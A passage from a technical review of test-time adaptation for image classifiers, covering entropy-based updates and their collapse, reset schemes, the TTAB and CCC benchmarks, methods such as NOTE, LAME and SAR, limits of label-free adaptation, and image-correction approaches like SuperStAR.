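new average = (1 − α) · old average + α · mean of the assigned numbers

In an invented example, two classes have true averages of 0 and 10, and the dividing line is at 5. If a fifth of the numbers assigned to the lower class belong to the upper one, the mean of the assigned numbers is about 2. With α = 0.1, the lower class's stored average moves from 0 to 0.2 and the dividing line from 5 to 5.1. A few more numbers from the upper class now fall on the wrong side, which pulls the average up further. If the error keeps growing, the lower class eventually covers all the data.

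How soon this happens depends on the update rate α, the error rate, how common each class is and how far apart the classes are. Hoang and colleagues create the errors themselves by flipping labels, so their analysis explains how errors lead to collapse but not why a network starts making them. They call a model collapsed when it stops predicting some classes that still occur, and they believe only a full reset can fix it.

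The final stage is easier to prove. *CAMA* (2026) shows that if every image in a batch has the same leading class, the average probability of that class is at least e^(−L), where L is the batch's average entropy. This minimum is 0.45 at L = 0.8 and 0.95 at L = 0.05, so lowering the entropy of such a batch forces nearly all the probability onto one class.

*ZeroSiam* (2025) describes how a model can also lower entropy without learning anything, by making all its scores larger. Press and colleagues found that the adapted weights kept growing in a long run without resets, but the growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so an operator watching for large weights would notice too late.

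### Wrong predictions can help at first

Tent can learn from images that the model gets wrong, so confident errors cannot be the whole explanation. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) adapted a model to ImageNet images with Gaussian noise after removing every image it had initially classified correctly, 45% of the total. Its accuracy on other noisy images still rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing. Even after they removed every image whose correct class was among the model's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.9 points.

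Their explanation is that entropy updates pull the embeddings, from which the last layer predicts a class, into tighter clusters. At first these clusters stay close to the embeddings of training images from the corresponding classes, and accuracy rises. Later they drift away, and accuracy falls. Over 50,000 updates with Tent, clustering improved in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. The distance from the training embeddings grew markedly only during the decline, and its growth had a correlation of −0.79 with the change in accuracy.

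This is a correlation, but it fits the way Tent works. The last layer stays fixed, so it presumably misclassifies clusters that have moved away from where they were during training. The number of useful updates before the decline also varied across datasets, so any fixed reset interval will be too short for some images and too long for others.

### RDumb++: resetting when predictions change suddenly

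Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, keeps RDumb's updates but replaces the fixed interval with a test for drift. The program tracks the recent mean μ and standard deviation σ of the entropy H, and resets the model when

|H − μ| / σ > 2.5

A second version applies the same test to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current class probabilities are from a reference based on earlier ones. Each version can use either a full reset, which restores all the adapted weights and the optimizer's state, or a soft reset, which moves the weights halfway back.

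On the medium level of CCC, RDumb averaged 41.6%. With full resets, the entropy test averaged 44.2% and the divergence test 43.8%, while both averaged 41.7% with soft resets. The entropy test with full resets beat RDumb by 5.7 points at the fastest speed of change but only 0.5 at the slowest, so it seems most useful when conditions change quickly.

Mishra's runs used one million images instead of 7.5 million, so they are weaker evidence of long-term stability. The threshold of 2.5 scored best on CCC itself, but an operator without labels could not choose a threshold that way. Mishra notes that entropy may be a poor signal when the classes are unbalanced or the model's own labels are noisy. The test could also miss a slow decline, because the running mean would follow it.

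### Resetting only the layers near the output

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, look for a narrowing of the predicted classes. For each batch, their method averages the scores of all images, applies softmax to get class probabilities p, and computes the concentration

C = p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K

C is entropy with the sign reversed, so it rises towards zero as the predictions concentrate on fewer classes. The method resets the model when C exceeds its running average. That average starts at a high value, and returns to it after each reset, to give the model time to adapt.

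The further C is above the average, the more layers the method restores, starting from the output. Lim and colleagues chose this order because earlier studies found that damage from wrong labels appears first near the output. With 15 layers and a reset share of one half, the method restores the last eight. A penalty then pulls the weights that mattered most under earlier conditions back towards their average values from before the resets. The penalty grows as the current model and the source model give different predictions for more images.

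Lim and colleagues tested this scheme on ETA and on ROID, a method that continually blends the adapted weights with the source weights. The table gives accuracy on CCC in per cent.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA, full reset every 1,000 updates (RDumb) | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA, adaptive and selective reset | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
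| ROID, full reset every 1,000 updates | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID, adaptive and selective reset | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

The best combination recovered 44% of the lost accuracy at the medium level and 28% at the hard level. Both the timing and the choice of layers contribute. In a smaller comparison at the hard level, the complete method reached 21.4%, compared with 17.2% for a version with a fixed interval of 20,000 updates and 16.0% for a version that always restored every layer.

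The method treats a sudden concentration of predictions as a reason to intervene, even when the camera really is seeing mostly one class. Lim and colleagues argue that such false alarms do little harm, and in one test run a lower threshold improved accuracy despite causing more of them. But performance depends heavily on how the concentration is computed. When they averaged the probabilities instead of the scores, accuracy at the hard level was 0.69%. They also tuned the settings on part of a held-out CCC run. The same settings worked on their other benchmarks, but those too consist of ImageNet-style pictures with known labels.

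### Why the CIFAR-10 study saw no collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse on a 256-batch CIFAR-10-C stream that switched to another corruption every 32 batches. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy on it had risen from 74.4% to 76.4%.

Length explains part of the difference from CCC. A CCC run has more than 450 times as many updates as the CIFAR-10 stream, which ends before RDumb would make its first reset. But length does not explain all of it, because Tent did not collapse even when Press and colleagues ran it on 100 million CIFAR-10-C images.

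A likely reason is that Tent learns from much better predictions on CIFAR-10-C. Batch statistics alone give about 80% accuracy at the highest severity, compared with 28% at the medium level of CCC. The number of classes may also matter, because a batch of 200 CIFAR-10 images contains about 20 from each class, while a batch of 64 ImageNet images leaves out more than 900 of the 1,000 classes.

The kind of noise can also determine whether adaptation works. Press and colleagues built a two-dimensional example in which Tent adapts successfully under moderate noise. When they added more noise in a direction that carries little information about the class, accuracy first rose and then collapsed, because Tent made its predictions more confident by giving that direction more weight.

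Adaptation can still collapse on CIFAR-10-C. Hoang and colleagues ran RoTTA, a method meant for changing conditions, through the benchmark 20 times, with images of the same class tending to arrive together. It did well in the first few passes, but its error rate kept rising and eventually exceeded the source model's. Tent also collapsed on CIFAR-10-C in the FoCTTA study, which used small batches and no resets. Stability over a few hundred batches is therefore weak evidence that a method will remain stable over months of use, particularly on a task with many classes.

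### The cost of a reset

A reset discards useful adaptation along with the errors. Lim and colleagues measured RDumb's accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset at the hard level. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, and the others raised it by 4.3 points. The average reset therefore lowered accuracy by about 2 points in the short run, though resetting avoids collapse later. After a harmful reset, RDumb needed an average of 214 batches, or nearly 14,000 images, to regain its earlier accuracy. With adaptive and selective resets, the average loss from a harmful reset was 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches.

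The selective method takes 0.200 seconds of computation per batch, compared with 0.125 for ROID with fixed resets. Both methods must store the source values of the weights they restore.

### Stable but still wrong

Methods that avoid collapse can still lose much of the benefit of adaptation. Hoang and colleagues designed PeTTA to limit updates as the model moves away from its source state. In Lim and colleagues' tests, it was more accurate than the source model at all three CCC levels, but its 22.6% accuracy at the medium level is below the 27.9% that Press and colleagues measured for batch statistics alone.

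Even with resets, adaptation can reduce accuracy. At the hard level, one of the three transformers that Press and colleagues tested scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation. Results also vary between implementations. At the same level, EATA scored 8.7% in Press and colleagues' tests but only 0.8% in Lim and colleagues' tests, where it fell below the source model.

The reset triggers also miss some errors. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) points out that, with two classes, a probability of 0.9 for one class has the same entropy as 0.9 for the other. Two models can therefore be equally confident and give opposite answers. If cats and dogs were equally common and a model consistently mistook each for the other, neither its entropy nor its predicted class frequencies would look unusual.

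Operators can roughly estimate accuracy without labelling the new images. The method in *The Entropy Enigma* adapts a model for 1,000 updates and counts how many predictions change on a fixed set of 1,000 images, giving more weight to predictions that were initially confident. Many changes suggest that the unadapted model was inaccurate on these images. A curve fitted on labelled datasets converts the weighted count into an accuracy estimate. Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 points on average, but by almost 22 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs.

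## Small batches, uneven classes and no labels: the TTAB benchmark

In the Continually Changing Corruptions test, the classes arrive in random order, and the researchers know the correct label for every image. In deployment, however, a camera beside a motorway may see only cars for minutes. A small device may process one image at a time, and its operator usually has no labels for checking whether a method's settings work. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced TTAB, a benchmark that compares adaptation methods across a wider range of conditions.

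The paper's abstract counts ten methods and its text lists eleven. Besides batch statistics, Tent and CoTTA, they include:

- SHOT, which adjusts the layers that compute features, so that predictions become confident for each image but varied across the batch
- T3A, which adjusts the last layer using typical features for each predicted class
- MEMO, which makes altered copies of an image and lowers the entropy of their average prediction
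- NOTE and SAR, which try to make adaptation stable on difficult streams

The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C at the highest severity. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 new photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes. OfficeHome and PACS test a change of style, such as from photographs to clip art or sketches. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, so a background that usually goes with one kind of bird can mislead the classifier. TTAB also includes streams of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with uneven classes.

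Zhao and colleagues ran most methods in an episodic version, which restores the source model before every batch, and an online version, which keeps adapting from one batch to the next. In both, they used the true labels to choose the learning rate or the number of update steps, so the results estimate what each method could achieve with well-chosen settings.

### Settings that an operator cannot check

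On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, a bad combination of learning rate and number of steps lowered accuracy by up to 59.2 points for Tent and 64.4 for SHOT. Taking several steps per batch raised SHOT's accuracy from 69.2% to 70.9%, but more steps reduced it to 68.4%.

Labels did not fully solve the problem. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues saved the model after every step and used the labels to keep the version that did best on the current batch. Accuracy rose for the first several batches and then dropped quickly. The best version for one batch may be overfitted to it, and adaptation to the next batch has to start from that version.

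Settings also transfer badly between conditions. In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022), Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues tuned Tent on each of 12 scenarios and applied each scenario's settings to the others. In the worst case, accuracy was 66 percentage points lower than without adaptation. With the settings that had the best average over all 12, Tent averaged 49.7% in seven new scenarios with batches of 16, compared with 52.1% for the unadapted ResNet-50. With the same settings on another publicly available ResNet-50, which differed only slightly in its training, Tent averaged 28.5%, compared with 53.4% without adaptation.

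Such failures don't show up in the entropy. Boudiaf and colleagues sorted a stream by class and ran Tent on it at three learning rates. The entropy curves looked like those of successful adaptation, but accuracy collapsed at two of the rates.

One partial remedy is to tune on data that already has labels. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends choosing all settings on the corruptions that ImageNet-C holds out for this purpose, then keeping them fixed. This should work best when the deployed images are corrupted in similar ways. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compared several ways of choosing settings without labels from the new images. Some were fairly dependable, but they still did much worse than choosing with labels, and they could change which method came out best. A published ranking of methods tuned with labels may therefore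 not hold for an operator who has none.

### The source model limits the result

Zhao and colleagues saved a ResNet-26 at many stages of its training and adapted each version. Versions that were more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation were also more accurate afterwards. SHOT could lower the accuracy of weak versions.

Models trained with AugMix or PixMix, another augmentation method, gained less from adaptation than models with ordinary training. Schneider and colleagues had seen the same with DeepAugment and AugMix. But the fully trained AugMix and PixMix models still had the highest accuracy after adaptation, so Zhao and colleagues' description of strong augmentation as bad for adaptation is misleading for anyone choosing a model.

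The training of the last layer also affects how well adaptation works. In another experiment, the researchers kept a good feature extractor and trained only the last layer, on images with very uneven classes. When the test images had the same class mix, SHOT raised accuracy from 87.4% to 94.6%. With a different uneven mix, the source model's accuracy was only 3.5%, which SHOT raised to 5.0% and Tent lowered to 1.9%. The last layer had learned a bias towards the classes that were common in training, and adaptation barely corrected it.

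### No method handled every shift

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The Waterbirds column covers the group of pictures on which each method did worst, and the last column covers unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs in a strongly uneven stream. All methods run online except MEMO, which restores the source model before each batch.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 | OfficeHome | PACS | Waterbirds | Uneven CIFAR-10 |
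| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source model | 55.7 | 87.2 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 70.9 | 94.5 |
| Batch statistics | 72.5 | 81.0 | 60.4 | 72.4 | 61.9 | 35.5 |
| Tent | 78.3 | 82.1 | 62.4 | 77.3 | 75.8 | 37.8 |
| SHOT | 79.0 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 82.2 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| T3A | 59.7 | 87.5 | 64.3 | 69.0 | 77.7 | 90.4 |
| NOTE | 76.0 | 87.3 | 62.1 | 72.3 | 56.7 | 93.8 |
| SAR | 78.1 | 82.0 | 62.1 | 77.3 | 65.4 | 38.9 |
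| MEMO | 61.9 | 89.2 | 62.4 | 60.6 | 65.7 | 98.8 |

Tent gained 22.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and lost 5.1 on CIFAR-10.1, even with settings chosen using labels. Nado and colleagues had likewise found that batch statistics reduced accuracy on ImageNetV2. But most methods gained a lot on PACS, so adaptation can also help with shifts that aren't synthetic. Sketches and cartoons probably change the values inside a network more uniformly than a new set of ordinary photographs does.

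*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), a second benchmark, also supports this. It tested 13 methods on five datasets. Recomputing batch statistics raised accuracy by 22.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and 13.5 on ImageNet-C, but by only 2.3 on DomainNet126, a collection of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. It slightly reduced accuracy on Office-Home. Yu and colleagues suggest that such shifts hardly change the means and variances in the normalization layers, which leaves the method little to correct. T3A, which doesn't recompute those statistics, was the best online method on both DomainNet126 and Office-Home but among the worst on corruptions.

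MEMO's 98.8% accuracy on uneven CIFAR-10 is probably due largely to the researchers using labels to choose its settings, including when to stop. If a batch contains almost nothing but ships, pushing all its images towards one answer classifies most of them correctly. On CIFAR-10-C, MEMO's accuracy was 61.9% with well-mixed classes but 87.3% when images of the same class arrived together. An operator without labels could not choose settings this way and so could not expect such a gain.

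### A batch of ships

Most of the damage in the last column comes from the batch statistics. In an invented example, one channel responds to water and has the value 5 for each of two trucks and 15 for each of two ships. The batch mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, so normalization gives −1 for the trucks and 1 for the ships. A batch of four ships with values of 14, 14, 16 and 16 has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 1, so the normalized values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Two of the ships now have the same normalized value as the trucks in the mixed batch.

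A batch of one image has a similar problem, because the layer then averages over the positions within that image. If the channel is 14 in half of a ship's positions and 16 in the other half, the normalized values are −1 and 1. A truck with values of 4 and 6 also gives −1 and 1, so normalization removes the large difference in water between the two pictures.

Tent's updates make the problem worse. After a run of batches with only ships, the decision boundary moves away from the ships, because this makes the model's predictions on them more confident. The boundary can move past the trucks, and the model then classifies the first truck it receives as a ship.

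In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured the effect with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. They used the same images in random order and in an order that kept images of the same class close together. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Random order | Classes grouped in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source model | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Batch statistics | 78.4 | 26.6 |
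| Tent | 81.2 | 23.6 |
| CoTTA | 82.2 | 24.5 |
| LAME | 55.9 | 63.8 |
| NOTE | 79.9 | 78.9 |

Larger batches reduced the damage for most methods because they covered more classes, but they also delayed the predictions. When a service puts images from several customers into one batch, one customer's images can affect the predictions for another's, by accident or on purpose.

### NOTE: a balanced memory

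NOTE normalizes each image separately and learns only from a balanced selection of past images. For each channel, it compares the image's own mean with the training mean and ignores differences that could be due to chance. In the example, the training mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5. With 100 positions in the channel, the mean of one image has a sampling error of 5/√100 = 0.5. NOTE ignores differences of up to four times that error, or 2. It therefore uses the training mean for an image with a mean of 11.5, but for an image with a mean of 16 it uses 14, which is the image's own mean moved 2 toward the training mean. The variance follows a similar rule.

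The layer therefore uses a mean of 13 to normalize the ship, whose own mean is 15, and a mean of 7 to normalize the truck, whose own mean is 5. After normalization, the ship's values stay positive and the truck's stay negative, so the layer has partly adjusted to each picture without erasing the difference between them.

For its updates, NOTE keeps a memory of 64 images and adds new ones as follows:

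1. While the memory has space, store every image with its predicted class.
2. Once it is full, check whether the new image's predicted class is the most common one in the memory. If not, the new image replaces a random image from the most common class.
3. If it is, the new image replaces one of the same class with probability m/n, where m is the number of such images in the memory and n is the number seen so far.

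If the memory holds 30 cars after 500 predicted cars, the next car has a 6% chance of entering. A predicted bicycle always enters, unless bicycles are already among the most common classes. After every 64 images, NOTE updates its stored statistics slightly and takes one entropy step on the images in the memory.

Both parts of NOTE contribute to its accuracy. When CIFAR-10-C images arrived grouped by class, NOTE misclassified 21.1% of them, compared with 24.6% for the new normalization alone and 27.5% for the memory alone. On driving images with artificial rain, whose classes cluster naturally, NOTE cut the error from 12.3% to 10.9%, while Tent raised it to 39.6%. NOTE's gain is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is safe to conclude only that NOTE did not raise the error as Tent did.

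The gain was also small on a harder task, ImageNet-C sorted by class, where NOTE reached 19.4% accuracy, compared with 13.9% for the source model. NOTE's memory balances predicted classes, so if the source model mislabels most images, the true classes in memory may still be very uneven.

Operators can't use all of NOTE on a finished model, because Gong and colleagues added its new normalization layers during training. Zhao and colleagues tried NOTE with ordinary batch normalization and got a 25.7% error on CIFAR-10-C with grouped classes, compared with 21.8% for a model trained with NOTE's layers. In their Waterbirds test, NOTE scored 14 points below the source model.

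### LAME: change the answers and keep the weights

LAME, by Boudiaf and colleagues, leaves the whole network fixed and corrects only its output probabilities. It assumes that images with similar features usually belong to the same class. If q_i is the model's prediction for image i and w_ij is the similarity between images i and j, LAME looks for new predictions z that minimize

Σ_i KL(z_i‖q_i) − Σ_ij w_ij (z_i · z_j)

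The first term keeps each new prediction close to the old one. The second rewards similar images for having the same class. LAME starts from z = q and repeats one update until the predictions settle:

new z_ik is proportional to q_ik · exp(Σ_j w_ij z_jk)

Suppose the model gives one picture probabilities of 0.90 for cat and 0.10 for dog, and a similar picture 0.45 for cat and 0.55 for dog. With a similarity of 1 and no other images, the second picture's score for cat becomes 0.45 · e^0.90 = 1.11, and its score for dog becomes 0.55 · e^0.10 = 0.61. After rescaling, the probability of cat is 0.65, so the answer changes from "dog" to "cat".

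In a video, the two pictures are often neighbouring frames of the same animal, in which case the change is probably right. In scenarios with grouped images, LAME gained 6.7 points on average, and up to 15 on ImageNetV2 sorted by class. It also kept its advantage with other source models, averaging 60.7% over five network architectures, compared with 56.9% for the unadapted models and 47.7% for Tent. LAME starts each batch afresh from the source model, so errors can't build up over time.

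In well-mixed batches, similar features are weaker evidence of a shared class. Boudiaf and colleagues acknowledge that LAME gives no noticeable benefit there and can lower accuracy by about half a point. Yu and colleagues found a much larger loss on CIFAR-100-C, where accuracy fell from 53.6% to 32.6%. LAME can therefore do harm even though it never changes the weights. It also can't recover information that the network's features have lost, and it has no neighbours to compare when given a single image.

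### SAR: normalization without a batch, and flatter solutions

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), which shares several authors with EATA, proposes SAR and favors networks that use group or layer normalization. These layers compute the mean and variance within one image, across several channels or all of them. Other images in the batch therefore don't affect the result, and the network normalizes each image as it did in training.

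SAR still updates weights by lowering entropy, but it first discards images whose entropy is too high. It then takes its step in a way that favors flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the entropy:

1. Calculate the gradient g of the entropy at the current weights θ.
2. Move a short distance ρ in the direction that raises entropy most, to θ + ρg/|g|.
3. Calculate the gradient there, and apply it to the original weights θ.

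If two settings of the weights both give an entropy of 0.2, but a small change to the weights raises it to 0.3 at the first setting and 1.0 at the second, SAR tends to move towards the first. A wrong update should do less damage there.

The choice of normalization layer matters more than SAR's careful updates. In a network with batch normalization, SAR had 20.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with grouped classes, compared with 55.7% for the source model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 with group normalization averaged 29.6% on ImageNet-C without adaptation, 23.2% with Tent and 42.0% with SAR. But SAR reduced accuracy under elastic stretching from 16.1% to 6.0%. For a small transformer on CIFAR-10-C, Tent reached 91.9% and SAR 91.3%.

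With a larger transformer on ImageNet-C, Yu and colleagues measured accuracy of 31.6% for the source model, 51.1% for Tent, 63.3% for SAR and 64.8% for EATA. SAR did well on most corruptions but reached only 40.1% under frost, compared with EATA's 66.2%. These tests of group and layer normalization used well-mixed classes, so they show that SAR makes entropy updates more stable under heavy corruption but are weaker evidence of how it handles uneven streams.

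### The same images, two sets of labels

Better layers and filters don't solve a more basic problem. Suppose a classifier sees 100 foggy photographs whose features form two clusters of 50. It correctly labels everything in the first cluster as a cat. The decision boundary cuts through the second cluster, so the classifier labels 20 of its photographs as cats and 30 as dogs. An entropy update moves the boundary out of the cluster, and the classifier then labels all 50 as dogs.

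| | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True labels in the second cluster | 50 dogs | 20 cats, 30 dogs |
| Accuracy before the update | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy after the update | 100% | 80% |

In case B, the 20 cats are the ones the classifier had recognised. The images, features, probabilities and entropy are identical in cases A and B, so a method that uses only these must treat both cases the same way. An update that helps in case A therefore does harm in case B. Assuming covariate shift, under which the correct label for a given image stays the same, does not help, because the training set had no foggy photographs and so doesn't determine their labels.

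TTAB contains a real example of this problem. ColoredMNIST has two classes of handwritten digits, and colour predicts the class differently in training and testing. The source model relied on colour and scored 14.4%. The best adapted model reached 32.9%, still worse than guessing. Reversing every answer from the source model would have given 85.6%, but the unlabelled images give no indication that the answers should be reversed.

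Ben-David, Lu and colleagues proved a general version in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). They studied methods that use labelled training examples and unlabelled new ones, and considered three assumptions: covariate shift, similar distributions of old and new inputs, and a single classifier that does well on both. They showed that no such method is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

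A similar limit applies to estimating lost accuracy without labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) showed that without assumptions about the shift, the available data determine a classifier's accuracy only if they also determine the correct label probabilities for the new inputs. Every label-free estimate of accuracy therefore depends on an assumption about the shift. The method in *The Entropy Enigma* assumes that a curve fitted on other datasets still applies, which may be why it did so badly on ImageNet-A.

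### Assumptions that give an answer

Under pure label shift, an operator can calculate the new class frequencies from the model's predictions. Suppose a model calls 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones sick, and it now calls 48% of all patients sick. If π is the true share of sick patients,

0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.48

so π is 0.4, and the operator can reweight the predictions accordingly. If a new scanner has also changed the images, the rates of 90% and 20% no longer apply. The calculation still gives a number, and it may look perfectly plausible.

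Other methods depend on different assumptions. Batch statistics work exactly if the shift rescales each channel by one linear rule and leaves the mix of classes unchanged. Tent helps if the boundary between classes should run between clusters, as in case A, and LAME helps if neighbouring images share a class. None of these assumptions fits all of corrupted images, new backgrounds and uneven classes, which would explain why Zhao and colleagues found no method that handled every shift.

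An operator may know which assumption is reasonable for a site. For example, consecutive video frames usually show the same objects, and a dirty lens does not change which animals walk past. This knowledge is a better basis for choosing a method than the method's average benchmark score.

### Objects that are not on the list

All these methods assume that every image belongs to a known class. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) describes a more realistic stream that mixes known and unknown classes, both of which can change over time. The system has to classify the known objects under the shift and reject the others.

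Unknown objects can be mislabeled, and adapting to them can also damage the model. If a classifier of animals calls a bicycle a dog, an entropy update reinforces the mistake and can change the predictions for real dogs. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem in street scenes, where a model classifies every pixel. The new scenes contained guardrails and a garbage truck, which were not among the model's training classes. Lee and colleagues report that long adaptation on such images made the model significantly worse, so they tried to filter out the misleading ones.

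Filtering by confidence is difficult because a shift such as fog also raises the entropy for familiar objects. A threshold strict enough to exclude most images of bicycles may also exclude many foggy images of cats, which are the most useful for adapting the model.

In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) tested how well current methods manage this trade-off. They compared SAR with OSTTA, UniEnt and SoTTA. They added corrupted house numbers and corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures to CIFAR-10-C. For ImageNet-C, they added corrupted textures, such as cracked mud, and corrupted objects from related but unknown classes, such as garlic bread for a model that knows hot dogs. They also varied the share of unknown images.

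The methods had difficulty both classifying known classes accurately and rejecting unknown ones, and their filters let some unknown images into the updates. Li and Shelhamer also propose a baseline that replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so a bicycle could get a low probability for cat, dog and fox at once. They present it as a way to explore the trade-off between accuracy and rejection, but it doesn't remove that trade-off.

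### What a few labels can buy

In the example with the two clusters, one label would be enough to tell the cases apart. A person could look at any of the 20 photographs whose answer the update changed, and a dog would mean case A and a cat case B. Real updates are less clear-cut, but checking them still takes few labels, because only images on which the old and new models disagree can show which is more accurate.

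Suppose the models disagree on 10% of images, and on those the adapted model is right 70% of the time and the source model 30%. The adapted model is then 4 points more accurate overall. If a person labels 15 of the disagreements and the operator keeps whichever model was right more often, the operator picks the better model about 95% of the time. Finding 15 disagreements by labelling images at random would take about 150 labels.

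Yes-or-no feedback can be enough for this choice. A person who can't name a bird's species may still be able to tell that the model's answer is wrong. Such feedback is less useful than a full label for training the model. A "no" reveals the right answer when there are two classes, but leaves 999 possibilities when there are 1,000.

Using labels only to choose between models doesn't improve the models themselves. When Zhang and colleagues used a few labels to choose a prediction rule for each batch, they avoided a collapse but barely improved on the unchanged model. In TTAB, Tent reached only 20.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with grouped classes, even though Zhao and colleagues had used labels to choose its settings. In both cases, the operator would have benefited most from using a small labelled sample to find out that the source model was best left unchanged.

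## Correcting the image instead of the model: SuperStAR and diffusion models

An operator can also leave the classifier unchanged and correct the images before they reach it. Because the weights don't change, errors don't build up in them over a long run, and one correction method can serve several classifiers. But a filter that removes noise may also remove the stripes that identify an animal.

### SuperStAR: choosing filters for a batch

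Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *DC4L*, built SuperStAR, a program that chooses image filters for a whole batch at a time. They assume that a natural shift such as snowfall lasts for a while, which gives the program time to collect a batch and work out a correction. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Convert the pictures to greyscale and summarize them by three averages: their brightness, the spread of their values, and their entropy. Entropy here measures how irregular a picture's values are and has nothing to do with class probabilities.
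2. Use a small decision tree to judge from these three numbers whether the batch is suitable for correction. If it is not, stop.
3. Let a learned policy choose one of eight actions, again from the three numbers. Four actions remove noise, three even out local contrast, and one does nothing.
4. Apply the action to every picture and measure how far the batch now is from a set of clean pictures.
5. Stop if the distance has fallen to 90% of its starting value or less, or if the last action reduced it by less than 0.5%. In either case, discard the last action. Otherwise return to step 2, for at most five actions in all.

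The distance in steps 4 and 5 is the Wasserstein distance. It pairs each picture in the batch with a clean one so that the pairs are as close as possible overall, then averages the gaps. If three pictures have brightness values 3, 5 and 9 and three clean ones have 2, 4 and 6, the best pairing follows the sorted order. The gaps are then 1, 1 and 3, so the distance is 1.67. SuperStAR compares 5,000 numbers per picture this way.

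Lin and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the highest reward. The reward was higher for batches closer to the clean pictures, with a penalty for changing a picture too much. The training corruptions were uniform noise and a change of brightness, neither of which exactly matches a test corruption.

A batch is suitable for correction if the classifier's accuracy rises as the distance falls. The decision tree learned to predict suitability from labelled pictures with six types of artificial corruption. When given one suitable and one unsuitable batch of held-out pictures with the same types of corruption, it rated the suitable one higher about 80% of the time.

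### What the bound on excess error requires

Lin and colleagues justify shrinking the distance with a bound:

error on corrected pictures − error on clean pictures ≤ α · TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of images. The images that the classifier mislabels form such a set, so the difference in error cannot exceed TV. The factor α is 1 unless the classifier is always right.

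With a clean error of 25% and a TV of 0.1, the error after correction is at most 35%. But a TV of 0.1 is very demanding, because it means that even an ideal detector could tell clean pictures from corrected ones only 55% of the time in an equal mix. Removing noise usually leaves some smoothing behind. If a detector could use this to tell the pictures apart with 95% accuracy, TV would be at least 0.9, and the bound would allow at least 90 percentage points of extra error. The bound is therefore small only if the filters almost exactly undo the corruption, which may be impossible because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, a corruption may have no inverse.

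The filters must also preserve the correct label. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) assumes that some mapping turns each corrupted picture into one from the original distribution. A program that replaced every foggy picture with a random clean photograph would meet that condition with a TV of zero, but the classifier's answers would be useless. Lin and colleagues' bound excludes such programs by assuming that every transform preserves the class.

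SuperStAR measures the Wasserstein distance, not total variation (TV). A faint tint on every picture barely changes the Wasserstein distance but can make TV large, because a detector could easily recognise the tint. The bound is a reason to try to make pictures look cleaner, but it doesn't guarantee that a smaller Wasserstein distance means fewer errors.

### One correction, six ways of training

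Lin and colleagues tested SuperStAR with six ResNet-50 networks, each trained differently. Two of the training methods are NoisyMix, which adds noise during training, and PuzzleMix, which combines parts of different images. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities.

| Training | Clean (%) | Noisy (%) | Noisy, corrected (%) | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
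| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 74.52 | 31.11 | 43.44 | 28% |
| AugMix | 75.94 | 41.90 | 50.87 | 26% |
| PuzzleMix | 75.63 | 41.48 | 46.94 | 16% |
| NoisyMix | 76.22 | 52.71 | 55.51 | 12% |
| DeepAugment | 75.86 | 59.07 | 59.48 | 2% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.26 | 55.39 | 61.43 | 30% |

Better training helped more than correction did. The ordinary network with SuperStAR was still almost 16 points below the DeepAugment network without it. The best result came from combining better training with SuperStAR. Compared with the ordinary network, training with DeepAugment and AugMix added 24.3 points, SuperStAR alone added 12.3, and all three together added 30.3. SuperStAR therefore added 6 points after the better training, about half of what it added to the ordinary network.

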